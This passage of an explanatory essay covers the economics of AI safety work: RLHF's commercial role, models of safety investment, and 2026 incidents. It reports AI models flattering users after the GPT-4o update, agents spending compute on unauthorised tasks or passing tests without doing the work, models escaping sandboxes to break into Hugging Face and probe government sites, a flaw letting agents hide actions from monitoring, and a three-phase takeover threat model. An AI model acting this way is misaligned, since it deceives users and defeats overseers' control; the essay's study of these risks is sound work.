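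Companies also had alternatives to RLHF that were better than plain imitation. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 learned by imitating model answers that human reviewers had rated highly, while its successor, text-davinci-003, used RLHF with a reward model. Christiano called the improvement real but modest. OpenAI may also have trained the two models on different data, so the improvement may not be due to RLHF alone.

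Besides being trained with RLHF, ChatGPT had a stronger underlying model than GPT-3, had trained on conversations, and was free on a public website. Christiano thought that most people hadn't noticed how much language models had improved since 2020, so any good chatbot that was easy to try would have amazed them. Someone who had tested text-davinci-002 in conversation disagreed and said ChatGPT was noticeably better from the first day. This suggests that easy access doesn't fully explain the reaction to ChatGPT, but the improvement could equally have come from the conversation data, the stronger model, or RLHF.

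In February 2023, Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, insulted and threatened several users. The writer Gwern Branwen guessed that Microsoft had trained it for a few months without RLHF. Habryka took this as evidence that companies needed RLHF to make chatbots they could sell.

Sydney is weak evidence for this, partly because the account of its training was a guess. Another participant thought Microsoft had trained it badly. Sydney often repeated itself, for instance, while text-davinci-002 and an early version of Google's LaMDA didn't, even though neither had been through RLHF. Sydney could also search the web, so users could influence its behaviour by publishing pages for it to find. ChatGPT couldn't be influenced this way at the time.

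The episode suggests why the comparison between text-davinci-002 and its successor could understate RLHF's commercial value. Two models can do about equally well on ordinary questions and still differ greatly when users try to provoke them. A company deciding whether to launch a chatbot has to worry about its worst answers, so a method that prevents those could remove an obstacle to launch even if it barely improved the average answer. Habryka thought RLHF was especially good at preventing bad answers because it gave developers finer control over what a model would say.

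### Would someone else have developed it?

Christiano had good reasons to think RLHF would have appeared without him. The idea was fairly simple, and earlier researchers had tried versions of it. He credited John Schulman's team with building ChatGPT, and he believed Schulman would have developed RLHF or something equally good because he specialised in reinforcement learning. Later in 2023, Christiano told Dwarkesh Patel in the podcast episode *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover* that his work on RLHF was "mostly a case of acceleration".

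Habryka replied that Schulman was also concerned about safety and might have avoided RLHF if someone had convinced him it would speed up commercial AI. Habryka added that nobody had hurried to copy OpenAI. Before ChatGPT, he said, Anthropic was the only other leading developer with its own RLHF system, and many of its staff had come from OpenAI.

Ignorance is unlikely to explain this delay, because the 2017 paper was public and several of its authors worked at DeepMind. Companies may have failed to see RLHF's commercial value, as Habryka's argument implies, or that value may have been small until the underlying models improved. Christiano said that most follow-up research to RLHF worked poorly on models as weak as GPT-3 and only later began to succeed. If RLHF itself also became valuable only as models improved, other companies would probably have adopted it soon after 2022, whatever safety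 researchers had done.

Another participant argued that if companies would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work must have had no effect, good or bad. Christiano answered that doing something sooner matters, and that this is the main effect of most scientific work. He is right, but this applies to the harm as well as the benefit. Safety researchers got a working system to study some months earlier, and investors got a product to fund earlier by the same amount. Crowding out, in which outside work replaces work a company would have paid for, therefore reduces both the benefit and the harm.

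Earlier investment may also do less damage than it seems. Christiano told Patel that if AI development slowed by a year, it would probably make up half to two-thirds of that time later, as researchers caught up on the easiest improvements. ChatGPT also led governments to start discussing AI policy sooner. Even so, he guessed that ChatGPT's publicity had done more harm than good by speeding up AI, although he wasn't sure. He thought alignment research reduced the risk of an AI takeover enough to outweigh the acceleration.

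### Speed and direction

Christiano and Habryka argued almost entirely about speed. RLHF could also have changed which kinds of AI systems companies built, and the evidence from InstructGPT is more informative on that question.

Before RLHF, researchers often used public collections of academic tasks to teach models to follow instructions. Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 on two of these collections, FLAN and T0, and people preferred InstructGPT to the resulting models 78% and 79% of the time. A computer could grade most of the academic tasks, such as classifying texts and answering questions, but tasks like these made up only about 18% of requests from OpenAI's customers. About 57% of requests were for open-ended writing and brainstorming, which have no correct answer to check.

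RLHF made it much easier to train models for conversation and general writing, because a reward model could grade anything that people could compare. Mathematics and programming already had automatic graders. In the two-application model, RLHF raised the productivity of research on an application that already had plenty of demand.

RLHF also favoured general assistants over specialised tools. InstructGPT became better at following instructions in other languages and answering questions about code, even though both were rare in its training data. A company could therefore train one model on a wide mix of customers' requests and sell it for uses those requests rarely covered. GPT-3 customers had needed to write careful prompts to get comparable results.

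But imitation alone would probably have led companies to the same kind of product. The version of GPT-3 fine-tuned only to imitate written answers already followed instructions better than the original, and Christiano expected that a chatbot trained on good conversations would have had about the same effect as ChatGPT. People must have wanted a general assistant that understands plain requests before RLHF, or ChatGPT couldn't have gained users so quickly. RLHF probably made that assistant better and brought it to market sooner, but it's much less clear that investors would have funded something different without it.

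RLHF also did not draw money away from building larger models. Ouyang and colleagues had found alignment to be the better investment, yet OpenAI went on expanding its computing capacity rapidly. A method that makes every model easier to sell also raises the return on building a more powerful one. Christiano told Patel something similar, describing alignment as one of several technologies that together make AI usable. Anyone who improves one of these technologies helps to reduce one risk but contributes to all the others.

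These assistants' obedience is a mixed result for safety. Ouyang and colleagues thought their models' greatest limitation was perhaps that they usually followed instructions even when doing so could cause harm. Developers can use RLHF to teach a model to refuse such requests, as OpenAI planned to, but the method only moves a model toward whatever its raters reward.

### When users become the raters

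Ouyang and colleagues knew that raters' preferences could teach a model the wrong behaviour. They noted that InstructGPT had learned from contractors, from the researchers who wrote the contractors' instructions, and from customers whose requests determined the tasks it was trained on. A customer might want a model that keeps people on its website for as long as possible, which isn't necessarily what those people want.

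In April 2025, OpenAI gave users a more direct influence on training by updating GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, with a reward based on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its answers. The updated model flattered users, encouraged their anger, endorsed their doubts and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes it as a model exploiting quirks in the people who judge its answers instead of giving better ones, the same weakness that Christiano and colleagues had tried to prevent in their simulated robots.

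GPT-4o was trained with several rewards, and OpenAI believes the changes in its update together weakened the main one, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In a hypothetical example, a candid answer scores 8 on the main reward and 4 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If approval counts for 10% of the total, the candid answer wins by 7.6 to 6.3. If approval counts for 40%, the flattering answer wins by 7.2 to 6.4. Above about 29%, training favours the flattering answer even though the candid one still scores higher on the main reward.

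Before the launch, the updated model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, none of which measured sycophancy. OpenAI also compared the reactions and usage of a small group of users who had the update with those of other users, and the group seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval and launched the update.

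OpenAI began the launch on 24 April and could see by 27 April that something was wrong. On 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million at the time and attributes the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback. The company promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, test for sycophancy, and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when users' reactions were good.

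Here commercial demand shaped a model's behaviour through the training process itself. A thumbs-up is an indirect sign of commercial demand, because people who like a chatbot's answers are more likely to come back, and a company with advertisers or investors to satisfy wants them to. But OpenAI's account doesn't mention revenue or investors, and the approval reward was only one of several changes that may have contributed. Thumbs-up clicks were also a poor measure of demand. Users liked individual answers from a model that OpenAI had to withdraw within days, so the company had trained it on what pleased people when they clicked rather than on what they wanted from the product.

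### RLHF in 2026

By the time of the GPT-4o update, human preference was one of many training signals. OpenAI said it also rewarded answers for being correct, helpful, safe and consistent with its written principles for how models should behave. It didn't publish how much each counted.

Since then, automatic graders have probably replaced some human ratings in the work that earns the most, because a person comparing two answers can't reliably tell whether a long program works. Human ratings are still useful for qualities no test can check, such as whether an explanation is clear or a reply is tactful.

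Investors' money has moved in the same direction. In 2023 investors were excited about a chatbot that RLHF had helped make enjoyable to talk to. By 2026, businesses were spending more on programming tools than on any other AI application, and customers judge those tools mainly by whether the code runs. RLHF therefore probably explains less of AI investment in 2026 than it did in the months after ChatGPT's release.

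## Which safety research do companies pay for without being pushed?

Companies adopted RLHF without being pushed because it gave their customers better answers. They have similar reasons to pay for other safety work that protects their sales, but less reason to pay for work that mainly protects other people. Economic models help explain which safety work falls into each group, and companies' published research gives some idea of what they do in practice.

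### Safety as a way to cut costs

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a developer that sells language model access to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use the model as a customer service chatbot. If the chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers rather than the developer's, but the developer can charge the agencies more for a safer model.

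The model has four stages:

1. The developer decides how much safety training to do.
2. Each client bargains with the developer over the fee for access.
3. Each client decides how much safety training to add, using its own data.
4. The clients compete with one another by choosing how much to produce.

A client's cost per unit of output is

c = a + b/n^β.

Here a is what a unit would cost with a perfectly trained model, b is the extra cost of accidents when the model has had hardly any safety training, n is the amount of safety training data, and β is how quickly more data prevents accidents. Suppose a is $10, b is $4 and β is 0.5. With one piece of data, a unit costs $14. With 100 pieces it costs $10.40, and with 400 it costs $10.20. Going from one piece to 100 saves $3.60 per unit, but going from 100 to 400 saves only 20 cents, so each client stops adding data when the next piece would cost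 more than it saves.

The developer's data counts toward every client's n, but it is less useful than the client's own data because it is less relevant to the client's work. Tsoy models this by raising the amount of the developer's data to a power between 0 and 1. If that power is 0.5, 10,000 pieces from the developer help each client as much as 100 of the client's own.

When the developer does more safety work, its clients at first do less by the same amount. If each client wants the equivalent of 150 pieces of work and the developer supplies the equivalent of 100, each client adds 50. If the developer raises its contribution to 150, the clients add nothing and their products are no safer. The products become safer only if the developer supplies more than 150.

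### Why clients spend too much and developers may spend too little

Competing companies do more safety work than would maximise the industry's total profit. A company with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can take customers from its rivals. The company gains from this, but the industry as a whole doesn't, because the customers have only moved from one company to another.

The size of this effect depends on the number of clients and how similar their products are. Tsoy measures similarity with γ, which runs from 0 for unrelated products to 1 for identical ones. With five clients, β = 0.5 and γ = 0.5, Tsoy's formulas imply that each client wants about 76% more safety data than would maximise industry profit. If γ rises to 0.9, each wants about 160% more.

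This extra work may still be good for customers. When the calculation includes customers' gains from cheaper products, the clients in the first case do about 4% too little safety work and those in the second do about 19% too much. The calculation still leaves out any direct harm to customers from accidents, so it probably understates how much safety work would be best.

Adding clients can lower the total amount of safety work that goes into each product, because each new rival reduces every other client's sales, and a client with fewer sales saves less money by preventing accidents. More competition therefore doesn't necessarily make products safer.

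The developer has the opposite problem, because its safety work benefits all its clients but it has to bargain for a share of their gains. Suppose it can win half of those gains through a fixed fee, its data again has an exponent of 0.5, and the clients also do some safety work of their own. The developer then does only a quarter of the safety work that would maximise industry profit. The clients would be better off if they jointly paid it to do more, but each bargains alone.

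In this case the clients make up for the developer's shortfall themselves, which costs them money but doesn't make their products less safe. The developer's decision affects product safety only when the clients leave all the work to the developer. Even then, the developer might do too much, because competing clients will pay a lot for an advantage over their rivals.

In Tsoy's model, a developer also invests less in safety if it charges by use, as Anthropic mainly does, than if it charges a fixed fee on top of its running costs. A higher price per use raises a client's costs and reduces its sales, so clients resist it more than they would a higher fixed fee, and the developer gets less of the benefit from its safety work.

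Tsoy limits the model to ordinary errors and leaves out catastrophes. The formula assumes that accidents become steadily rarer as training data accumulates, which suits a chatbot that sometimes gives bad advice. A disaster that has never happened provides no such data and might cost far more than any of the companies could pay.

Tsoy also assumes that more safety training never makes the AI less useful. Tsoy reasons that companies have already chosen the balance of safety and usefulness that costs them least, and that more data only helps them reach it. If some safety work does make an AI less useful, as the research on the alignment tax found, companies will do less of it than Tsoy predicts. Tsoy's model therefore shows most clearly that companies will pay to prevent frequent mistakes that annoy their customers, as long as the fix doesn't make the product less useful.

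### How a weak rule can make AI less safe

A developer and its clients can also try to leave safety work to each other. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows how a safety standard can encourage this. In the simplest version of the paper's model, a developer brings a general AI system to some level of safety, then a client adapts it for a particular use and can make it safer. Safer products earn more revenue, and the two companies agree how to split it before either starts work.

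Suppose a developer and its client split the revenue equally, each unit of safety brings in one unit of revenue, and a company that adds x units of safety pays x². Without regulation, each company adds 0.25, and the finished product reaches a safety level of 0.5. Now a regulator requires the product to reach at least 0.49, which it already exceeds. The developer can then stop doing any safety work, because it knows that the client must reach 0.49 alone or leave the market. The client earns 0.245 and pays 0.240, so it stays. Safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49, while the developer's profit rises from about 0.19 to 0.245.

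The fall is small in this example, but Laufer and colleagues show that it grows with the developer's share of the revenue. They also prove that in this version of the model, some weak standard for the client will backfire however the companies divide the revenue, as long as each gets some.

Standards for both companies can have the opposite effect. If the regulator requires a safety level of 0.5 from the developer and 1 from the finished product, safety doubles and each company's profit rises from about 0.19 to 0.25. Companies therefore have a selfish reason to ask for regulation. Both would like to agree to this much safety work, but without the rule, each could earn more by breaking the agreement once the other had done its part.

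In Tsoy's model, by contrast, a minimum standard for either the developer or its clients never reduces safety work, although a strict one might lead clients to give up AI or drive the developer out of the market. Tsoy attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' simpler account of costs, competition and bargaining.

It probably also matters whether companies agree on money before or after the safety work. In Laufer and colleagues' model, they divide the revenue first, so the developer keeps its share even if it leaves all the safety work to the client. In Tsoy's model, the developer does its safety work before it bargains, so doing less raises its clients' costs and lowers what they will pay for access. A developer that sets its prices after building an AI model is closer to Tsoy's case, while one that signs a long revenue-sharing deal in advance has more opportunity to cut back on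 safety work.

### When an AI agent wastes its owner's resources

An AI agent may also use a company's computing power for something the company doesn't want, such as finding a way to pass a test without doing the work. The company loses the work the agent could have done, so even a company that cares only about profit wants to prevent this. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), by Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, examines whether market prices would limit this waste.

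In Pinter's model, each firm gives an agent a fixed amount of computing capacity. The agent divides this capacity between useful work and an unauthorised task, choosing the split that maximises the firm's expected profit plus a score from the unauthorised task. The owner knows this but can't control how the agent uses the capacity.

Prices discourage waste. When agents everywhere do less useful work, firms have less use for employees, so wages fall. Lower wages and the shortage of useful AI work both make an extra unit of that work more profitable. In Pinter's main numerical example, if agents did half as much useful work, the value of an extra unit would rise by about 74%. Because profit counts in the agents' objective, this draws them back toward useful work.

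This discipline is weak because it works only to the extent that an agent's objective includes profit. An agent that had learned only to pass tests would not respond to wages at all. Correcting an AI system this way is also expensive, because it works through a fall in output and pay.

Risk shared by many firms weakens the discipline further. Pinter assumes that unauthorised work makes an economy-wide disaster more likely, because agents may damage other companies' systems, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. A disaster would destroy much of the firms' income but would not change the agents' scores. As a disaster becomes more likely, useful work therefore loses value relative to the unauthorised task, so agents do more unauthorised work, which raises the risk again.

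If q is the probability of a disaster and ρ is the share of income that would survive it, the agent multiplies profit by

m = 1 − q + ρq.

For example, with q = 14% and ρ = 1%, m is 0.86, so a dollar of profit counts for 86 cents. With q = 99%, it counts for about two cents.

The same economy can end up in different states depending on what the agents expect one another to do. In Pinter's example, agents can settle at spending about 3% of their capacity on unauthorised tasks, which makes the probability of a disaster about 14%. But if each agent expects the others to spend 87% on such tasks, a disaster is almost certain, so profit hardly matters and each agent spends 87% too. A third equilibrium, at 35%, is unstable because small errors in the agents' expectations would grow. Pinter chose these figures to illustrate the mechanism, and they assume a disaster that destroys 99% of output.

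To get more realistic figures, Pinter asked AI models from four companies to estimate how much capacity agents would waste, how likely a common disaster would be and how much income would survive it. The central estimates in all 12 responses led to a single outcome, in which agents wasted 1% to 7% of their capacity and the probability of a disaster was 0.1% to 1.3%. Common risk added at most 0.13 percentage points to the waste. But in two of the 36 additional scenarios the AI models supplied, the probability of a disaster was about 68% or 83%. All these figures are AI models' guesses about AI models, and Pinter treats the exercise as exploratory.

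Pinter also lets owners pay for checks on their agents. Owners have some reason to do this because an agent that wastes less earns them more, but no single owner benefits much from making a disaster less likely for everyone. More checking doesn't necessarily help. When all firms check more, their agents do more useful work and wages rise, which makes useful work less profitable and cancels part of the improvement. A small coordinated shift of money from computing capacity to checking can make people better off because it reduces waste without reducing useful output, but competing firms have too little reason to make that shift by themselves.

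### What companies publish

These models suggest that companies will pay most readily for safety work that prevents their own losses. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) partly test this in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities, and classified 1,178 as research on safety and reliability.

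Many papers have authors from several institutions, so Strauss and colleagues divided the credit for each paper among the institutions according to their share of its authors. By this count the companies produced 1,527 papers and the universities 3,578. Safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities', so the companies did not neglect safety in general.

But the companies concentrated on alignment and on testing models, mostly before release. Strauss and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for words related to eight areas where AI in everyday use might do serious harm. Only 67 company papers (4%) dealt with any of these areas, compared with 217 university papers (6%). Strauss and colleagues conclude that companies severely neglect these risks.

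The table gives their counts for each area. The last two columns, calculated from those counts, adjust for the universities' larger total output.

| Area | Company papers | University papers | Per 1,000 company papers | Per 1,000 university papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, including false answers and coding errors | 24 | 28 | 16 | 8 |
| Medicine | 9 | 53 | 6 | 15 |
| Finance | 9 | 36 | 6 | 10 |
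| Misinformation | 8 | 53 | 5 | 15 |
| Disclosure and auditing | 7 | 15 | 5 | 4 |
| Effects on users' behaviour, such as persuasion and flattery | 6 | 16 | 4 | 4 |
| Advertising and hiring | 5 | 16 | 3 | 4 |
| Copyright | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Companies wrote about accuracy at twice the rate universities did, but about misinformation at a third of the universities' rate. This is roughly what the economic models predict, because a chatbot's false answer harms the customer who is paying for it, while a false story that a customer writes with the chatbot's help mostly harms other people.

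Medicine and finance fit the prediction less well, because hospitals and banks would presumably pay for reliable AI. Companies may leave such work to specialists, or avoid publishing evidence that someone could use against them in court. Strauss and colleagues point out that detailed records of how people use AI can reveal bias, privacy leaks and manipulation, which all create legal risks for the company. A company could therefore have a financial reason to fix a problem and a reason not to publish research on it.

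Profit doesn't explain everything that companies study. Strauss and colleagues trace some of the work on alignment and testing to researchers' fear that AI could threaten humanity's existence. They regret this influence because they think it distracts from present harms. But this influence also means that companies pay for some research their customers didn't ask for, at least while they employ people who care about it.

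The evidence is limited because the counts for individual areas are small and a keyword search can miss papers that use other terms. Papers are also a poor measure of spending. Strauss and colleagues cite reports that Google DeepMind was holding back research for competitive reasons, and a company would have most reason to keep its commercially valuable safety work secret. The gap between companies' work on accuracy and their work on misinformation could therefore be even wider than the gap in published papers.

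Few company or university papers examined the safeguards around AI products. Strauss and colleagues found only four on moderating and filtering model output, although companies rely on such systems. None of the papers on users' behaviour dealt with addiction or with people forming relationships with chatbots.

### Safety that comes with capability

Companies don't need to pay separately for a kind of safety that improves whenever they build a more capable model. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) investigated which kinds do. It combined models' results on a dozen ordinary tests, including mathematics and general knowledge, into a single capability score, then measured how closely this score tracked the same models' results on tests that researchers used to measure safety.

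About half of the safety tests largely measured capability. The table gives some of the correlations between capability and safety test scores across the chat models that Ren and colleagues examined. A correlation near 1 means more capable models almost always did better on the safety test, and one near −1 means they almost always did worse. For comparison, ordinary capability tests correlated with one another at 0.68 on average.

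| What the test measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Recognising what is morally acceptable | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Giving answers that people prefer in conversation | 0.62 to 0.79 |
| Avoiding bias, on three tests | −0.37 to 0.33 |
| Resisting attempts to get around safeguards | −0.43 to −0.28 |
| Not simply repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological, chemical or cyber attacks | −0.88 to −0.81 |

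A company can therefore report better results on the first three kinds of test just by building a larger model, and call this progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call the practice "safetywashing", and suggest that companies do it to look responsible and researchers do it to win grants.

Capability itself probably explains much of these correlations, though safety training could explain some of them if the companies with the most capable models also did the most safety training. Ren and colleagues found a similar pattern in base models, which had not yet gone through the training that turns a model into an assistant. Among base models, the correlation was 0.70 for avoiding misconceptions and 0.64 for one of the tests of conversation.

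The results are more than two years old and come from models much weaker than today's. A kind of safety can also be important even if it improves with capability, since a chatbot that repeats fewer misconceptions is better for its users. The correlation shows only that companies were likely to get this improvement anyway, so outside funders would achieve less by paying for it.

For problems at the other end of the table, building a more capable model makes things worse, and companies pay for a remedy only if they have some other reason. They sometimes have one for limiting dangerous knowledge, as when OpenAI put stricter filters on GPT-6.2 Astra. These filters mostly protect people other than the customer, but a company whose AI helped someone build a weapon could expect lawsuits and new regulation.

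Flattery is a harder case because customers may like it, as the GPT-4o update showed. OpenAI withdrew that update once the flattery became obvious, but a company would have much less reason to fix a milder form that kept users happy.

### Can safety be a business?

If companies pay for safety work that protects them, other firms can make a living by selling it. Apart, an organisation that trains AI safety researchers, partly through hackathons, makes the case for such businesses in *AI safety needs to scale, and here's how you can do it*. It contrasts $67 billion a year of investment in AI development with $250 million for AI safety, and argues that safety researchers could close some of the gap by selling to the commercial market. The figures are old, and Anthropic's share sale alone raised more than $67 billion.

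Apart expects demand for several kinds of product. Businesses that use AI might buy protection against leaks and hostile instructions from security firms such as Lakera. They might also pay for tools that trace how an AI system reached a decision, particularly in fields such as medical imaging, where doctors need to trust the answer. Developers could hire outside testers to find faults before their customers do. Apart also sees a commercial future for interpretability, partly because studying a whole large model takes more computing power than most researchers can afford.

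Supporters of for-profit safety work also point out that non-profits depend on a few donors, so one donor's collapse can end many projects at once. A non-profit can spend years on research that its donors like and nobody uses, whereas a business finds out quickly whether anyone wants its product. The usual precedent is cybersecurity, where companies bought protection once break-ins became expensive, and a large industry grew to supply it.

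A commenter on Apart's essay objected that the $67 billion must already pay for a good deal of work on reliability, security, monitoring and interpretability, since most of the AI work they saw at their ordinary job was of this kind. The essay's author agreed. If even 5% of the investment went to such work, it would come to $3.35 billion, more than 13 times the $250 million that Apart counted as safety funding. Comparing $67 billion with $250 million is therefore a poor way to estimate how much companies spend on safety. The $250 million may mostly be spending on safety problems that the market doesn't address.

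The main objection to for-profit safety is that customers pay to prevent only their own losses. Suppose a start-up can build one of two monitoring tools, each of which would cut a customer's yearly risk of some accident from 10% to 5%. The first stops agents from deleting the customer's records, a $2 million loss, so the customer would pay up to $100,000 a year for it. The second stops agents from attacking other companies, which would cost those companies $20 million and the customer $500,000 in legal fees. The second tool would prevent about $1 million in expected harm each year, but the customer would pay only up to $25,000 a year for it, so the start-up's investors will want it to build the first.

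Starting more safety companies wouldn't solve this problem, because they would all sell to the same customers. They might even draw researchers away from the second tool by paying more for work on the first.

The objection is weaker when the same product protects both the customer and the public. A tool that records everything an agent does could detect an attack on another company as easily as the loss of the customer's own files. Better interpretability might help a bank explain its loan decisions and help a researcher find out whether a model is deceiving its users. In such cases customers pay for a public benefit without meaning to. How often this happens depends on how similar the customer's problems are to the public's, and methods for finding common errors may be of little use against a rare catastrophe.

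Another problem with outside testing is that the company paying for the test usually wants to pass it, so a tester that fails too many products may lose customers to a more lenient one. Insurers have a better reason to want accurate results, since they lose money when they underestimate a risk, but they care only about the losses their policies cover.

Apart warns founders that commercial pressure can distort their research, and advises them to take investors' money late, keep control of the company and avoid growing before they have dealt with the conflict between profit and safety. This advice may protect a founder from investors who want to drop the second tool, but it doesn't provide a customer who will pay what the tool is worth to everyone else.

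## What does outside safety research add if companies react to incidents anyway?

Charities and governments can fund safety tools that are worth more than customers will pay. But much of the research they fund resembles work that AI companies also do for themselves. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium analysis* (2026), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that two reactions can cancel out most of what such research achieves. Companies pay for less safety work when outsiders do it for them, and both companies and governments worry less when they see fewer failures. The essay appeared after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, and it argues that both reactions have become much more important since then.

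### Free safety work and cheaper safety work

In the essay's model, a company spends on safety until another dollar of safety work would earn it no more than a dollar spent developing capabilities. Suppose the company does the most valuable safety work first, so that the first unit is worth $199,000 to it, the second $198,000, and so on. If each unit costs $100,000, the company stops at 100 units.

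Now outsiders supply 20 units for free. If their work is exactly what the company would have done, the company cuts its own work to 80 units and the total stays at 100. This is full crowding out, and clients in Tsoy's model respond in much the same way when their developer does more safety work. If half of the outsiders' work deals with problems the company wouldn't have paid to solve, the company cuts only 10 units and the total rises to 110.

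Full crowding out also saves the company $2 million, and published research can save money at every company that uses it. According to the essay, companies would probably spend most of these savings on developing AI faster, but the harm would be minor because their safety budgets are small.

Research that makes safety cheaper, by contrast, changes how much safety the company wants. If a new method cuts the cost of a unit of safety work from $100,000 to $80,000, the company does 120 units instead of 100. That is 20% more safety work, even though spending falls from $10 million to $9.6 million. Inventing a cheaper way to run safety tests can therefore add a good deal, at least until the company would have invented it too, even though running a test for the company may add nothing.

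Nobody has measured how much crowding out happens in AI safety. The essay suggests it probably mattered little until recently, because companies had few commercial reasons to work on the most extreme risks. Companies now do more of the research themselves. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes safety research moving from universities to the companies that build the leading models. This could mean companies are replacing outside researchers, or that outsiders lack the access they need to study the newest models.

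One case from 2026 suggests that outside safety research adds something to what companies would do anyway. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the outside groups METR and Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's internal systems and found several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI had missed these flaws despite having good commercial reasons to find them. It might have found them later, in which case the outside groups sped up the discovery, much as safety researchers may have sped up the development of RLHF.

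### Fewer failures, less alarm

The essay's second argument would apply even if outside research replaced no company work at first. Visible failures make people worry about AI, which leads to more safety work. That work prevents failures, so people worry less and safety work declines. The essay compares this cycle to a thermostat. Safety work settles at a level that seems adequate for the failures people have seen, which may be far below what is needed, especially if AI systems learn to hide their faults.

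Suppose an incident would make the company more afraid of lawsuits and regulation, so that every unit of safety work became worth $50,000 more to it. The company would then want 150 units instead of 100. If the chance of an incident is 50%, it does 125 units on average. Now suppose that outsiders supply 20 units, which leads the company to do 10 fewer, and that their work cuts the chance of an incident to 30%. The company would average 115 units at that lower chance, but it does 10 fewer, or 105. Adding the outsiders' 20 units brings the total back to 125.

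If the outside work cuts the chance of an incident to 20%, total safety work falls to 120 units, five fewer than without outside help, but an incident becomes 30 percentage points less likely. Five units of safety work cost only $500,000, so the trade looks excellent unless the lost work would have prevented something far worse than the incident.

That is what the essay fears. It divides the development of AI into three phases:

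1. AI systems can't take over the world, even if nobody restrains them.
2. They could take over if companies didn't monitor and restrict them, but these controls still work.
3. They can take over whatever controls companies use, so they have to be aligned.

Failures act as warnings only while people can recover from them. In the essay's view, large, recoverable failures early on would therefore be welcome, because they might lead governments to agree on a treaty before the third phase. The essay tentatively suggests that companies shouldn't yet adopt the controls they will need in the second phase, because those controls could hide the warnings. It calls safety work that prevents warnings at most "a bit harmful", since smaller failures might prompt companies to do the same work anyway.

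*When is AI safety research harmful?* gives another reason why a lack of failures could be dangerous. If companies get as far as deploying AI with human-level general abilities, there have probably been few major AI catastrophes, so the people in charge may underestimate the danger to themselves. But the paper leaves open whether they would be too reckless or too cautious overall, because people are generally risk-averse.

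### The Hugging Face break-in and its aftermath

The events of 2026 partly test the second argument. In July, OpenAI was testing models without their usual safeguards because it expected a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, to contain them. The models exploited a software vulnerability to reach the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI then reduced the internet connections available to models in training, but kept some for jobs such as logging and authentication.

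OpenAI also paused some development, and in August it published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. The post cited the break-in and early evidence that Astra, an upcoming model, might be dangerously good at hacking.

In September, a model in training used a configuration error to get out again and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI announced the pause hours after disclosing other incidents from the summer. In one, agents found keys for accessing Department of Education data but collected only public information.

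During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents probe its own defences. The agents found vulnerabilities in almost all the services that still had a connection. OpenAI repaired the flaws and cut its training environment off from the internet. Training resumed on 1 October. Later that month, METR and Redwood said they hadn't verified OpenAI's repairs to the flaws they had found.

This sequence fits the thermostat analogy well. OpenAI did more after each failure, and its first response was too weak to prevent the second escape. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the July incident showed that the company couldn't rely on sandboxes alone. OpenAI now monitors its models whenever they use tools internally, and it requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use or from internal use to customers.

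The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra fits the argument less well. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was more prone to deception than its predecessors and more likely to exceed its instructions. The warning came from safety research, through tests run before the model reached any customers, rather than from an attack on another company.

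Outside researchers can raise alarms too. Condon reports that, according to the testing group Transluce, agents that seemed to be OpenAI's tried and failed to hack a Department of Education website. OpenAI had not confirmed this. Research that detects failures can therefore increase the number of warnings, while research that prevents failures reduces it. The essay also says that demonstrations of misbehaviour can make people more aware of the risks, but it raises the concern that early tests could stop small problems from becoming large, alarming ones.

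Anthropic's delay is harder to interpret. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes an essay in which Amodei said Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. He said no incident had caused the delay. If so, the company acted without a new incident to prompt it, although its rival's troubles and its own earlier incidents had presumably made it more cautious.

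Anthropic's prospectus mentioned a delay of more than a month, which it explained as protection against theft of the weights. A company has a commercial reason to prevent such theft, so this part of the delay fits the claim that companies pay for safety that protects them. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical newsletter, points out that only Anthropic knows when training was due to start. It still argues that Anthropic delayed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

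Governments reacted less than the essay's argument requires. After the September disclosures, President Trump said the United States wouldn't be "putting on brakes", though he had agreed with China's president to share information about AI dangers. The companies tightened their own rules within weeks, so for now incidents seem to influence developers more than they influence American law.

### Different AI, or the same AI later?

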